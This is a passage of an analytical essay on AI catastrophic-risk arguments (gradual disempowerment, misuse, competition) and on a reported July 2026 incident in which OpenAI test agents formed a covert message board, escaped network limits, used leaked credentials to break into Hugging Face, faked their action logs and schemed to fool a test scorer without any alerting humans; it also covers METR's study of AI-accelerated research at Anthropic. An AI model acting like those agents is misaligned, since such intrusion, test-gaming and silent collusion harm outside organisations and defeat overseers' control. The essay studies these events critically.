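*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose control even if every AI did what its owner asked. It observes that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well, partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems can't run without people. Shops sell coffee to ordinary people because ordinary people have money, and they have money mostly because somebody needs their work. Wages have made up around 60 per cent of the American economy for over a century.

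Kulveit and colleagues think this second influence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it. If AI becomes better and cheaper than people at nearly all work, it will weaken. They trace how this could happen to a state:

1. AI does more and more of the work, and the state replaces the income tax that workers used to pay with taxes on the profits of AI firms.
2. The state has less reason to keep its people educated, healthy and free to invent things, because its revenue no longer depends on them.
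3. It automates its police and army. Human soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and a government that mistreats the families they come from risks a coup. Machines remove both limits, and they also make it easier to stop a protest before it starts.
4. Officials rely on AI to write and interpret laws, which become so complicated that citizens can't understand or challenge them without AI.
5. Elections continue, but a government that ignores the voters or takes away their rights has much less to lose.

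To illustrate the second step, suppose a state spends $1 billion on training nurses and engineers, which raises their lifetime earnings by $4 billion. At a tax rate of 30 per cent, the state gets back $1.2 billion, so the training pays for itself. If competition from AI reduces the gain in earnings to $1 billion, the state gets back only $0.3 billion. It may still fund the training out of kindness or because voters insist, but it no longer has a financial reason to.

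Kulveit and colleagues argue that the obvious remedy, taxing AI firms heavily and giving everyone an income, would make people dependent on a state that needed very little from them. The policy would solve poverty but give the state more power over the poor, who would have to hope that the state stayed benevolent.

They distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people live comfortably, perhaps better than today, but no longer decide where society is going. In absolute disempowerment, people can't get what they need to live, because AI firms outbid them for land and energy or because supplying humans is no longer profitable. Relative disempowerment is considerably more plausible, and it doesn't necessarily lead to absolute disempowerment.

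The best historical evidence comes from rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue instead of taxing their citizens. Kulveit and colleagues say such states can become less answerable to their people, and can use the money to keep the army and the elite loyal. This supports the claim that people lose influence when the state needs them less, but doesn't show that they lose all of it. Norway grew rich from oil and remained a democracy, probably because its institutions were already strong. Pensioners in many democracies receive more from the state than they pay in, yet politicians court them because they vote. People can evidently keep political power after the state stops needing their labour, at least while other people still run the state.

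This argument contains none of the four parts of the assumption. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classes gradual loss of control as unintentional, with no single agent or defining event behind it. But the argument depends on the demanding premise that AI will be able to replace people in almost every role, including as soldiers and officials. Someone who thinks human work will remain necessary has little reason to accept the rest of the argument.

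### Misuse

When people use AI to harm others, they supply the goal themselves. The AI only has to be capable enough to help, so the danger doesn't depend on whether AI systems have aims or improve themselves.

Developers already treat misuse as a practical matter. In September 2026 OpenAI classed GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the Critical level for cyber capability, the highest in its safety framework, and gave only a small group of testers access to the full cyber abilities. In June Anthropic found that its Mythos 5 model, without safeguards, could significantly help attackers who already had ample resources, but judged that it hadn't crossed the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. These are the companies' own judgements about what their models could help someone do, and they don't measure how likely anyone is to try.

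Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in the Knight Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that training a model to refuse harmful requests can't be the main defence against misuse. A model asked to write a persuasive email can't detect whether the user wants to sell shoes or steal a password. An attacker can also split the work into steps that each look innocent. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather improve email filters, fix vulnerable software, and screen orders for materials that someone could use to make a biological weapon. They add that AI also helps defenders, because a company can use it to find flaws in its own software before attackers do.

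That argument is convincing for phishing, where defenders have had decades of practice and one successful attack is rarely a disaster. It is less convincing for a new ability that arrives before anybody has prepared for it. A hospital may take months to repair a fault that an AI found in an afternoon. Restricting access for those months would give defenders time, even if the restriction eventually failed. The delay could matter more for biological weapons, since a single success might kill many people.

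### Can people notice and correct gradual harms?

The main objection to Christiano and to Kulveit and colleagues is that slow problems give people time to respond. Narayanan and Kapoor make this objection most fully. They call AI "normal", meaning that it resembles electricity or the internet, which transformed society over decades and under human control. Even if an AI method were invented overnight, they argue, building useful products with it and getting people to change how they work would take time. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly forty years, until their owners rearranged the buildings and the work around it.

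Narayanan and Kapoor think adoption is slowest where mistakes are most serious. Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the company's tests, but in practice it missed two-thirds of cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. Failures like this make hospitals and regulators cautious. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that an AI will have to work well on minor decisions before anyone trusts it with major ones.

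They also expect people to still have plenty of work. As AI takes over existing tasks, they expect more jobs to consist of telling it exactly what to do and checking what it did, much as factory workers went from making things by hand to running machines. If they are right, Kulveit and colleagues' premise that society will stop needing human labour is false.

Since nobody can foresee every failure, Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to concentrate on resilience, the ability to take a shock and keep functioning. For example, after automated trading apparently contributed to a sudden stock market crash in 2010, regulators introduced rules that halt trading when prices move too fast. For AI, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend protecting the free press and whistleblowers, requiring companies to report accidents, hiring technical experts into government, and developing early-warning systems. They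 also favour competition and openly available models, so that society doesn't depend on a few companies.

Petr Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) that stories of gradual disempowerment include only feedback that makes things worse, and leave out the people who would organise against it. Workers who lose their jobs may strike, vote for bans or riot, and any of these could change the outcome. This is slightly unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who do discuss protest and regulation, though mostly to explain why they would fail. But Kulveit and colleagues don't show that people would wait until it was too late to resist, and opposition would be most effective early on, while the economy still needed workers who could strike.

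Jedlička doesn't find this entirely comforting, because he thinks the expectation of very powerful AI could cause an upheaval before such AI exists, just as a rumour can ruin a healthy bank if enough customers withdraw their money. Society might avoid the slow decline but have a violent conflict instead.

People learned to manage the hazards of aviation, medicine and nuclear energy, but Sienicki and Sienicki observe that this shows only that institutions can improve, not that the safeguards in a particular case will be good enough. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves give social media as an example of regulation failing. Companies competed to make their feeds more compelling, and regulators were slow to act because the harm was hard to prove. When a car crashes, by contrast, people know at once and can usually find out why. Gradual disempowerment would be much more like the harm from feeds than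 like a car crash, so it is the kind of problem people have been worst at correcting.

### Competition

Kulveit and colleagues reply that people may notice the problem and still be unable to stop, because anyone who stops alone will lose. A company that insists on close human oversight will be slower than its rivals. A country that keeps people in charge of its army and economy may fall behind one that doesn't. Christiano likewise expects some states to sharply slow their adoption of AI and then decline economically and militarily.

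Narayanan and Kapoor answer that such races are familiar and that governments know how to end them. Steamboat companies, meatpackers and mining companies once neglected safety, until regulation made them bear the cost of the harm. Carelessness can also be bad for business. Cruise took more risks than Waymo in developing self-driving cars, lost its licence and fell behind. Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect countries to compete by lowering safety standards either, because most of the accidents from unsafe AI happen in the country that allows it. Countries raced to build nuclear weapons, for example, but didn't compete to make nuclear power stations less safe.

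Narayanan and Kapoor have the better argument within one country, since a government can impose the same rule on every company, but their argument is weaker between countries. Their reasoning about nuclear power applies to accidents, whereas the temptation that Kulveit and colleagues describe comes from the advantages of AI that works properly. If a country replaced its soldiers with effective machines, its neighbours would feel pressure to follow even if the machines caused no accidents. Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly exclude military AI from their essay, so they don't answer the competition argument where it is strongest.

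They also concede that if a person has to approve every decision an AI makes, the person will either approve decisions without properly checking them or lose out to a less safe system. They prefer methods such as audits, automatic cut-offs and monitoring that calls in a human when something looks wrong. These could preserve control with much less human review. But they rely on somebody recognising that something is wrong, which Christiano expects to become harder.

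### Dependence that people can't undo

The other reply is that by the time people want to reverse course, they won't be able to. In a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, Christiano imagined that humanity had delegated its work to 100 billion AI employees. People who then changed their minds would have nobody else to do the work, and the AI employees could stop them from trying to change course.

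Dependence alone is enough to create the first of these obstacles. If hospitals relied on AI surgeons and stopped training human ones for twenty years, they couldn't switch off the AI and have people operating the next day. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) makes a similar argument about government. Each time officials let AI decide without them, they lose some of the expertise and standing they would need to challenge it later, until they have formal authority but no real power. This process is plausible, but the argument doesn't show that it's irreversible.

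People can depend on AI in general without being stuck with a particular AI. A hospital that can't do without AI surgeons can still replace a bad one with a better one. The loss of control is irreversible only if something also prevents people from choosing a replacement. The available AIs might all have the same fault, the people who benefit from the present system might block any change, or the AIs might resist. The last possibility is Christiano's second obstacle, and it would again involve something like the influence-seeking systems from the second half of his story.

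The argument for irreversible dependence is therefore weaker than the one about competition. But Narayanan and Kapoor can't rule out such dependence, because they say they don't know what will come after the period they describe. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to their essay, argues that the effects of AI may be gradual only at first. Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence gives good reason to expect time for correction in the early decades, but it is weak evidence about the later world that worries Kulveit and colleagues, in which AI can do nearly everything.

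### How bad and how likely

Kulveit and colleagues call the risk substantial and say it could end in human extinction, but they don't estimate its probability. They quote the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who in 2024 estimated a 50 per cent chance that humanity would go extinct as a result of gradually giving up control to general AI. He thought the handover would most likely happen between 2030 and 2040.

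Christiano gave a lower figure for a broader range of outcomes, including both sudden takeovers and gradual decline. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, he guessed that failure to align AI makes the future about 10 per cent worse in expectation, though he said he had made the number up. This could mean a 10 per cent chance of losing everything of value, a certainty of losing a tenth of it, or anything in between.

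Narayanan and Kapoor expect serious systemic harm, including greater inequality, mass surveillance and the erosion of democracy, but think it is unlikely to be existential. They refuse to give probabilities because they see no similar past events to count and no reliable model to calculate from. That objection applies especially to Critch's estimate of 50 per cent. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found that bold claims often lacked support. They recommend paying less attention to the worst imaginable outcome and more to how society is using AI and who controls it.

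Relative disempowerment seems a realistic danger if AI becomes able to replace most human work, because it requires only that governments and companies keep responding to the incentives they already have. Extinction requires many more steps, and people would have strong reasons to resist each one. Nobody has given evidence that justifies assigning extinction a high probability.

### Different dangers, different measures

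Some measures would help against both a takeover and a gradual loss of control. Accident reporting, whistleblower protection and independent experts in government would help people see what AI systems are doing. Narayanan and Kapoor think even people who disagree deeply about AI could support these measures.

Other measures reduce one risk but increase another. Letting only a few closely watched organisations build powerful AI makes sense if the danger is a single uncontrollable superintelligence, but it could concentrate power and so worsen the risk that people lose their influence to governments and large companies. Making powerful models freely available spreads power more widely, but it also makes misuse easier and a dangerous AI harder to contain. In their follow-up essay for the Knight Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue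 that governments can improve resilience without extraordinary powers, but they acknowledge that governments have so far been reluctant to invest in it.

Gradual disempowerment by itself is therefore a poor argument for the most drastic measures against a takeover, such as a ban on training more capable models, but it is a good argument for measures that would do little to stop a hostile superintelligence. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring how many important decisions AI makes, taxing AI revenue to support human participation, limiting what AI may own, and speeding up democratic processes. They expect limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps, because companies will try harder to get around a limit the more money it costs. They also say nobody has a convincing plan for the long run.

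Their argument is also a reason to keep people in some jobs that machines could do better. If only human officers may arrest people, a government that wants to imprison its opponents has to find officers willing to do it. That protection would be worth having even if police robots were completely reliable, because they would then carry out the arrests.

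## The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face without being told to. Hugging Face is a company that hosts models and datasets for AI developers. The break-in is a real case to compare with the arguments of Carlsmith and Christiano, who had to rely on thought experiments and small laboratory examples when they described how AI might work against people.

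Two reports published on 26 August describe the incident. OpenAI explains in its technical report what the agents did and why its safeguards failed. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is an outside account. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment, though OpenAI gave them free use of its models and could remove confidential details from what they published.

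### From a spreadsheet to a break-in

The trouble began in May, when OpenAI gave an agent a spreadsheet task during a training run. The task depended on files the agent couldn't open. The agent kept trying, and eventually attempted to reach the internet through software that many agents shared. A few days later, another agent that was missing a file used the same software to leave a note asking for it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and the software became a message board that nobody at OpenAI had planned.

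By 26 May some agents had reached the internet, and a team at OpenAI had seen signs of both the message board and the forbidden access. On 27 June a security alert led staff to the message board again, but they decided they didn't need to stop the test. A week later the agents were so active that the shared software crashed. Investigators found that agents had taken administrator control of it, so they fixed the flaw and started again with a clean copy. Testing resumed on 7 July, and the next day agents set up a new message board.

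OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them used the new board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. On 10 July one agent found login credentials for Hugging Face that people had left exposed on the internet, and it shared them. The next morning an agent obtained data from inside the company's systems. Hundreds of others then stopped their own work to help, and in all about 700 took part in the attack.

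The agents ran their own commands on 41 of the systems that process datasets for Hugging Face's live service. They gained administrator-level access to part of its infrastructure, downloaded four private collections of code and copied some private data. One agent proposed a change to the company's code, but the change never reached the live service. Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July and announced the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI connected the break-in with its own agents on 20 July, after the agents set off an alarm by attacking OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data.

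### What the agents were after

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well AI can exploit flaws in software. In each task, the agent must use a given flaw to obtain a hidden piece of data, which proves that it got in. But some tasks are impossible because the flaw doesn't provide a way in. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model.

Within hours of setting up their board, the agents had worked out how to produce the hidden data without using the flaws. They thought this wouldn't be enough, because they had read a paper about the test and expected the scorer to check how they had obtained the data. They hoped to learn more about the scorer from records stored at Hugging Face. But OpenAI's version of the test didn't check the method, so the agents could have passed without attacking anyone.

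Wijk and colleagues used AI to classify the reasons that 100 agents gave for joining the attack during its busiest hour of recruitment. The reasons come from each agent's chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out as it works. An agent could have several:

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of other attempts | 89 |
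| Shared infrastructure or login credentials | 66 |
| Looking around for anything useful | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Getting the target software reset | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

About 60 of the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand or reach the scorer, and about 30 to find solutions or records. OpenAI's simpler explanation is that the agents were trying to cheat by finding solutions online. The first account fits the evidence better, because many agents already believed that their task was impossible, which would mean there was no proper solution to steal.

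The exact numbers are less certain. Wijk and colleagues didn't have time to check the classifications carefully, and the two main motives were often hard to tell apart. They also relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available OpenAI model, to analyse the records. Copies of that model had taken part in the attack, and the investigators found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was studying. But the disagreement about motive matters little for the question of long-term goals, because the agents wanted to pass the test whether they were after the answers or the marking scheme.

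### How far ahead the agents looked

Passing a test is not a long-term goal, because the goal ends when the test is scored. This is true even though some agents worked towards it for days.

The tasks that the agents discussed support this reading. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was more than forty times as likely to come up as any other. If the agents had wanted access to computers for its own sake, those with easy tasks would have had just as much reason to join. Agents with easy tasks may have finished before they found the board, but submitting an answer ended an agent's run, so an agent with a lasting aim would have had a reason to delay submitting.

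The agents' deception was also mostly aimed at the test. They tried to alter the records of their own actions, and about 7 per cent of the records Wijk and colleagues examined contained faked entries, all of them small experiments. The agents reasoned about how to fool the automatic scorer and rarely considered how to avoid being caught by people. An AI scheming in Carlsmith's sense would mainly have to fool people.

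Some of the agents' actions are harder to explain as attempts to pass their own tests. Several ran experiments that could ruin their chances of passing but might produce information for the others. One agent, which still had a large computing budget, hesitated to end its run to get such information. It then reasoned that its chances of passing might already be close to zero, and wrote, "Sacrifice rational." Another agent abandoned a similar experiment because the risk to its own score was too high.

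OpenAI had trained the models to work together using an official tool, and it thinks they carried this habit over to improvised channels. That would explain why the agents helped each other without requiring a long-term goal. But working together also let the group keep its project going longer than any single agent would have. The agent that started the main board passed its notes to another agent with the same task and more computing time. On 19 July, agents running on a different model found material left over from the earlier activity and used it to regain administrator access to OpenAI's shared software. The project still seems to have been about passing tests, though.

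### The four parts

The break-in shows goal-directedness by far the most clearly of the four parts of the assumption. The agents kept looking for new ways to pass the test in situations nobody had prepared them for. Their interest in infrastructure and credentials also fits one part of Carlsmith's argument that agents may seek power, because more access was useful to them even though they had no evident plans for it after the test.

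Recursive self-improvement, by contrast, played little or no part. The agents built tools, some of which made it easier to build more. They organised files, set up mailboxes and developed rules for who could change what. Wijk and colleagues think the group did things that even a very long-running agent probably couldn't have done alone. This resembles Hanson's view that humanity's power comes from its culture. But the agents didn't train a better model or change the one they ran on, so the group became more capable by sharing information.

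It is harder to say whether the 1,200 cooperating agents counted as a single agent. About 95 per cent of those in the attack were copies of the same research model, which OpenAI had trained to be unusually persistent, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. One agent acted as a coordinator and sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 per cent joined in.

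But the agents also disagreed and got in one another's way. One complained that somebody had overwritten its work despite an instruction to leave it alone. Another asked to email a researcher for access to a dataset, and a third vetoed the idea as manipulative. At least one agent refused to join the attack because it considered the attack malicious. No single agent made all the decisions, and a different agent led the attack itself.

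However, the group behaved like a unified agent in one important way, because none of its members informed on the others. Wijk and colleagues found between three and six agents that considered alerting a person, and none that tried to. If each of the 1,200 agents had independently had a 1 per cent chance of alerting someone, the probability that none would do so is 0.99¹²⁰⁰, or about six in a million. Either the chance was much lower than 1 per cent, or the agents' decisions weren't independent. Both are plausible, because the agents had no obvious way to contact anybody and almost all of them were copies of one model.

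Bostrom expected such secrecy from a unified AI. Drexler doubted that systems with different training would conspire, so the incident doesn't refute him, but it shows that using many systems adds little safety when they are copies of each other. A group of separate agents may be able to cause the trouble that people expect from a single AI.

### Other unauthorised actions in 2026

Other companies' agents have done similar things. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during wrongly configured tests dating back to April. One model published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. In September the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported on an early version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with its cyber filters switched off. The model attacked simulated targets outside its task in 29.2 per cent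 of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Wijk and colleagues mention that agents from other companies have also set up improvised message boards. We can't combine these cases into one rate, because the tests differed and we can't work out from Anthropic's three break-ins how often its models behaved properly. But the cases make it unlikely that the behaviour was limited to one OpenAI model.

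### Mueller's objection

Milton Mueller, who studies internet governance at Georgia Tech, doubts that AI systems are becoming autonomous in any worrying sense. In *Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), he argues that claims of AI autonomy rest on anecdotes from laboratories and that people notice misalignments and correct them.

The incident contradicts the first part of his argument more clearly than the second. It started in a laboratory test, but the agents attacked a real company and took real data. A sceptic can reply that people had created very unusual conditions. OpenAI had switched off safeguards to measure what the models could do, given them impossible tasks by mistake, and used a research model that it never intended to release. In early experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that its models' tendency to attack outside systems could fall by more than 99 per cent when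 they ran with the instructions and software its customers use.

That is a good reason not to expect every coding assistant to break into companies. But outside tests, customers also often ask for things that can't be done. The spreadsheet task in May had nothing to do with hacking, and the agent still looked for a way around its restrictions. A large drop in the rate of such behaviour may also be less reassuring if companies run many more agents. At Hugging Face, one agent's discovery brought in hundreds of others.

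A milder version of the sceptical reading, that the agents didn't understand what they were doing, doesn't fit many of them. Fortune (2026) wrote in July that the AI didn't know it was hacking, and quoted Adrien Carreira, who had helped write Hugging Face's own report, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Carreira may well be right, since the agents showed no wish to do harm. But Wijk and colleagues later found many agents that recognised that the attack was outside their task. One wrote that the user had authorised only the target server, not Hugging Face. These agents usually went ahead anyway, so knowing the rules better wouldn't have been enough to stop them.

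Mueller's claim about correction is partly true, since people made the sort of corrections he has in mind. They noticed the break-in, and Hugging Face ended it within three days. By 23 July OpenAI had shut down the family of research models responsible and restricted access to them, and it later stopped training models derived from the main one.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warnings in the weeks before the break-in. In early July it repaired a fault in the software but didn't deal with the agents' tendency to look for ways around the software, and they found another way within days. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* traces the behaviour back more than two months and reports that OpenAI concluded alignment had failed as much as security.

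Training had also been making the problem worse. OpenAI found cases in which an agent got a reward for breaking out of its task's limits. In one, it was supposed to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original, but it found the original and copied it. Such rewards taught the model to do similar things again. During one of the training runs behind the research model, agents probed systems outside their tasks more and more often. The usual process of improving a model had therefore strengthened the fault before people noticed it, though Mueller can still say that they did eventually notice.

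Luck may also have helped contain the attack. Early on 12 July, many of the agents stopped running at the same moment, including all the main coordinators that Wijk and colleagues had identified. The investigators don't know why. So the attack was already winding down when Hugging Face cut off the remaining agents the next day. OpenAI's later corrections were incomplete. On 20 September, an OpenAI agent in training again got past network restrictions and consulted an outside chatbot.

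### From a break-in to a catastrophe

The incident shows that AI agents can harm outsiders in ways nobody intended, without improving themselves or having a goal that clearly lasts beyond their task. Critics who call AI safety concerns speculative because nobody has built a self-improving AI with a long-term goal therefore have to explain why this kind of harm doesn't count. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the agents' actions misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks.

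The break-in is much weaker evidence that AI could cause a catastrophe. Breaking into a company is very different from holding on to power while governments and other companies try to take it back. When Hugging Face cancelled the agents' credentials, some of the remaining agents reported the loss to the board, and one decided to wait because it thought the service was overloaded. They don't seem to have realised that people were shutting them out, or tried to prevent it.

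However, the agents didn't have to defeat anybody for long to pass the test, so we can't tell what they would have done if they had. The investigation didn't cover whether they would have been willing to do something worse, how training had produced their behaviour, or most of what happened after 13 July. To learn whether such agents could have longer-term goals, researchers would have to look for ones that try to keep their access after it stops being useful for their task.

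## AI that speeds up AI research at Anthropic

AI helps to build better AI, although the agents that broke into Hugging Face did not improve the models they ran on. Some of the best evidence of how much AI helps comes from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. METR, which also measures the time horizons of AI models, spent eleven weeks studying whether AI was speeding up the company's research. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, concludes that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the increase.

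### What METR measured

Anthropic invited METR to examine internal information and gave it access from 12 August to 29 October. METR's researchers saw test scores for unreleased models, records of computing power and algorithmic efficiency, staff numbers, internal surveys, and documents about research that AI had done by itself. They also interviewed about 15 employees. In a few cases Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive.

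The clearest figure comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests into one number. Since October 2025, the scores of the company's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR, which also considered evidence it couldn't publish, judged that the rate of progress in October 2026 was about twice the rate between March 2024 and October 2025. It wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

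El Louadi's smooth curve of AI progress ended at about the point where this acceleration begins, and he allowed that AI might speed up later. But the acceleration is less certain than the confidence interval suggests. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old rate, depending on how the tests are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. The lowest estimate would hardly count as acceleration. METR also warns that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make an ordinary year look fast.

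The estimate applies to well-specified tasks, which a program or a language model can grade. A model could become much better at repairing code that comes with tests without becoming much better at choosing what to research, because it may take years to find out whether that choice was good. METR's estimate may also be too low, because some growth rates seem to have risen again recently and the index has sometimes lagged behind the models' effects in the real world.

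In the documentation for its Haiku 5.5 model, Anthropic had earlier reported a 1.7-fold acceleration. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models. The blogger thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at released models could argue that progress jumped once, at Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at the same rate. A single jump would be less worrying than a lasting increase in speed, but the best evidence against a single jump comes from models that outsiders can't test.

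Most METR staff on the project came to believe that the rate of progress had about doubled, though they still disagreed about parts of the evidence. They had reason to doubt that they would find a clear acceleration. Ideas get harder to find and progress has depended on ever more computing power, so some other input would have had to grow remarkably fast.

### What Anthropic removed

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to remove anything that wasn't public, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could only disclose the removal and describe the missing evidence in general terms. It acknowledges that the public therefore has to rely on METR's judgement much more than is ideal.

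Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He said in a statement, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster, which would increase the risks that METR worries about. This argument is reasonable, but it would justify hiding the most evidence when AI is speeding up research the most, which is also when the public most needs that evidence.

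Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, so it may have wanted investors to hear that its products were improving twice as fast as before. METR had less reason to exaggerate. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its work, although AI companies give it free use of their models. In May, METR (2026) also criticized Anthropic after reviewing its argument that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research, finding that the company hadn't adequately supported it. METR's record is a good reason to take its conclusions seriously, but other researchers haven't seen the evidence, so they can't check it for mistakes.

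### How much of the acceleration is due to AI?

METR is confident that the acceleration didn't come from faster growth in the computing power used to train models. It tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, though other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. On that estimate, if the rate rose from 1 to 1.9, it would have risen only to about 1.2 without AI.

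Anthropic's staff told METR that they mostly use AI as an assistant and that it does relatively little research entirely on its own. In informal polls, employees with access to the best internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports that this was double what staff had estimated a few months earlier for Claude Mythos 5. METR treats these polls as very weak evidence, because people answered them quickly and speeding up employees doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

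Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators of the Hugging Face break-in, thinks that a figure of that size may nevertheless be about right. She works for METR but took no part in this assessment and hasn't seen the full version. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from the doubled rate to how much faster the researchers must be working:

| What has to speed up | By how much | Why |
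|---|---|---|
| Overall progress | About 2 times | METR's estimate |
| Improvement of algorithms | 2 to 3 times | Training compute also contributes to progress, and its growth didn't speed up |
| Researchers' work, at first | 4 to 9 times | Testing ideas also takes computing power |
| Researchers' work, by now | Perhaps 10 times | They have already used up the easier ideas |

The third row comes from a simple model in which researchers' work and computing power for experiments matter equally. Progress is then proportional to the square root of each, so if computing power is fixed, researchers must work four times as fast to double their progress and nine times as fast to triple it. Cotra says the final figure is very uncertain.

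A tenfold speed-up would require AI to help with almost everything the researchers do. If a tenth or more of their original work still went at the old speed, it would be the kind of bottleneck Thorstad describes and would keep the overall speed-up below tenfold. AI could possibly help that widely, since it can assist with planning and reading as well as with code. But that is a lot to infer from a doubled test score, and something else may have caused part of the acceleration.

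One candidate is computing power for experiments, which is different from the computing power that trains the final model. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, reasons that a company whose researchers suddenly have more ideas to test will want to run more experiments. He uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt in which software progress depends on research labour *L* and computing power for research *C*:

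progress ∝ L⁰·⁵⁵ × C⁰·⁴⁵

Suppose software progress becomes 2.5 times as fast. If computing power (*C*) stays the same, labour has to grow by a factor of about 5.3. If *C* also grows by a factor of 2.5, labour has to grow only by the same factor, and computing power accounts for 45 per cent of the gain. Tadepalli concludes that AI is responsible for less than half of the acceleration. On that view, AI would have raised the rate from 1 to less than 1.45, and other factors would have supplied the rest of the increase.

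Tadepalli infers the growth in computing power partly from Anthropic's incentives. METR saw the company's internal figures, but Cotra notes that Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for its attribution to AI, so the public can't tell whether METR allowed for Tadepalli's explanation. Even if Tadepalli is right, AI still feeds back into AI research, because the extra experiments were more useful when AI could help design them. But if each round of improvement also requires many more chips, the process can't go faster than the company can get them.

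### Has Anthropic crossed its own threshold?

Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of commitments about how it will manage the risks of more capable models. The version that took effect in July 2026 includes a threshold for dramatic acceleration. As Cotra summarizes it, Anthropic meets the threshold when two things are true:

- Overall progress is going, or the company expects it to go, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research.
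- The acceleration is plausibly due to AI automating research, and not to computing power or other inputs.

US companies must file a document about their business before they sell shares to the public. Cotra reports that Anthropic stated in its filing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, and she thinks it already has.

She may be right, but METR's figures aren't enough to show it. The index rose 1.9 times as fast as before, slightly less than the doubling the threshold requires, and the confidence interval includes values above and below two. The threshold also compares progress with the fastest sustained rate in the past, which may have been higher than the average. Suppose a company's models used to gain 10 points a year on average but gained 12 a year in their best sustained period. If they now gain 19, progress is 1.9 times the average but only about 1.6 times the best earlier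 rate. But Anthropic can also meet the threshold by expecting such an acceleration before it measures one, and the attribution to AI only has to be plausible.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day as the assessment, METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks, including where it stands against its policy.

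### When feedback speeds itself up

A doubled rate is not necessarily an intelligence explosion. To tell the difference, economists use a model of how AI research feeds back into itself, and it has the same form as the one from Ord in the first section, dA/dt = kAʳ. Suppose AI does all the research, and the amount of research it does grows in proportion to its capability *A*. Then *r* is the return on research effort. The time needed for the next doubling is roughly the present capability divided by the rate of growth:

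doubling time ∝ A/Aʳ = A¹⁻ʳ

When capability doubles, the next doubling time is therefore 2¹⁻ʳ times the last one. If *r* is 0.5, it is 2⁰·⁵, or 1.41 times as long. If *r* is 1.2, it is 2⁻⁰·², or 0.87 times as long. The results soon differ a great deal, even if the first doubling takes a year in every case:

| Return on research effort (r) | Each doubling, compared with the one before | First four doublings | Next four doublings |
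|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.41 times as long | 7.2 years | 29 years |
| 1 | Equally long | 4 years | 4 years |
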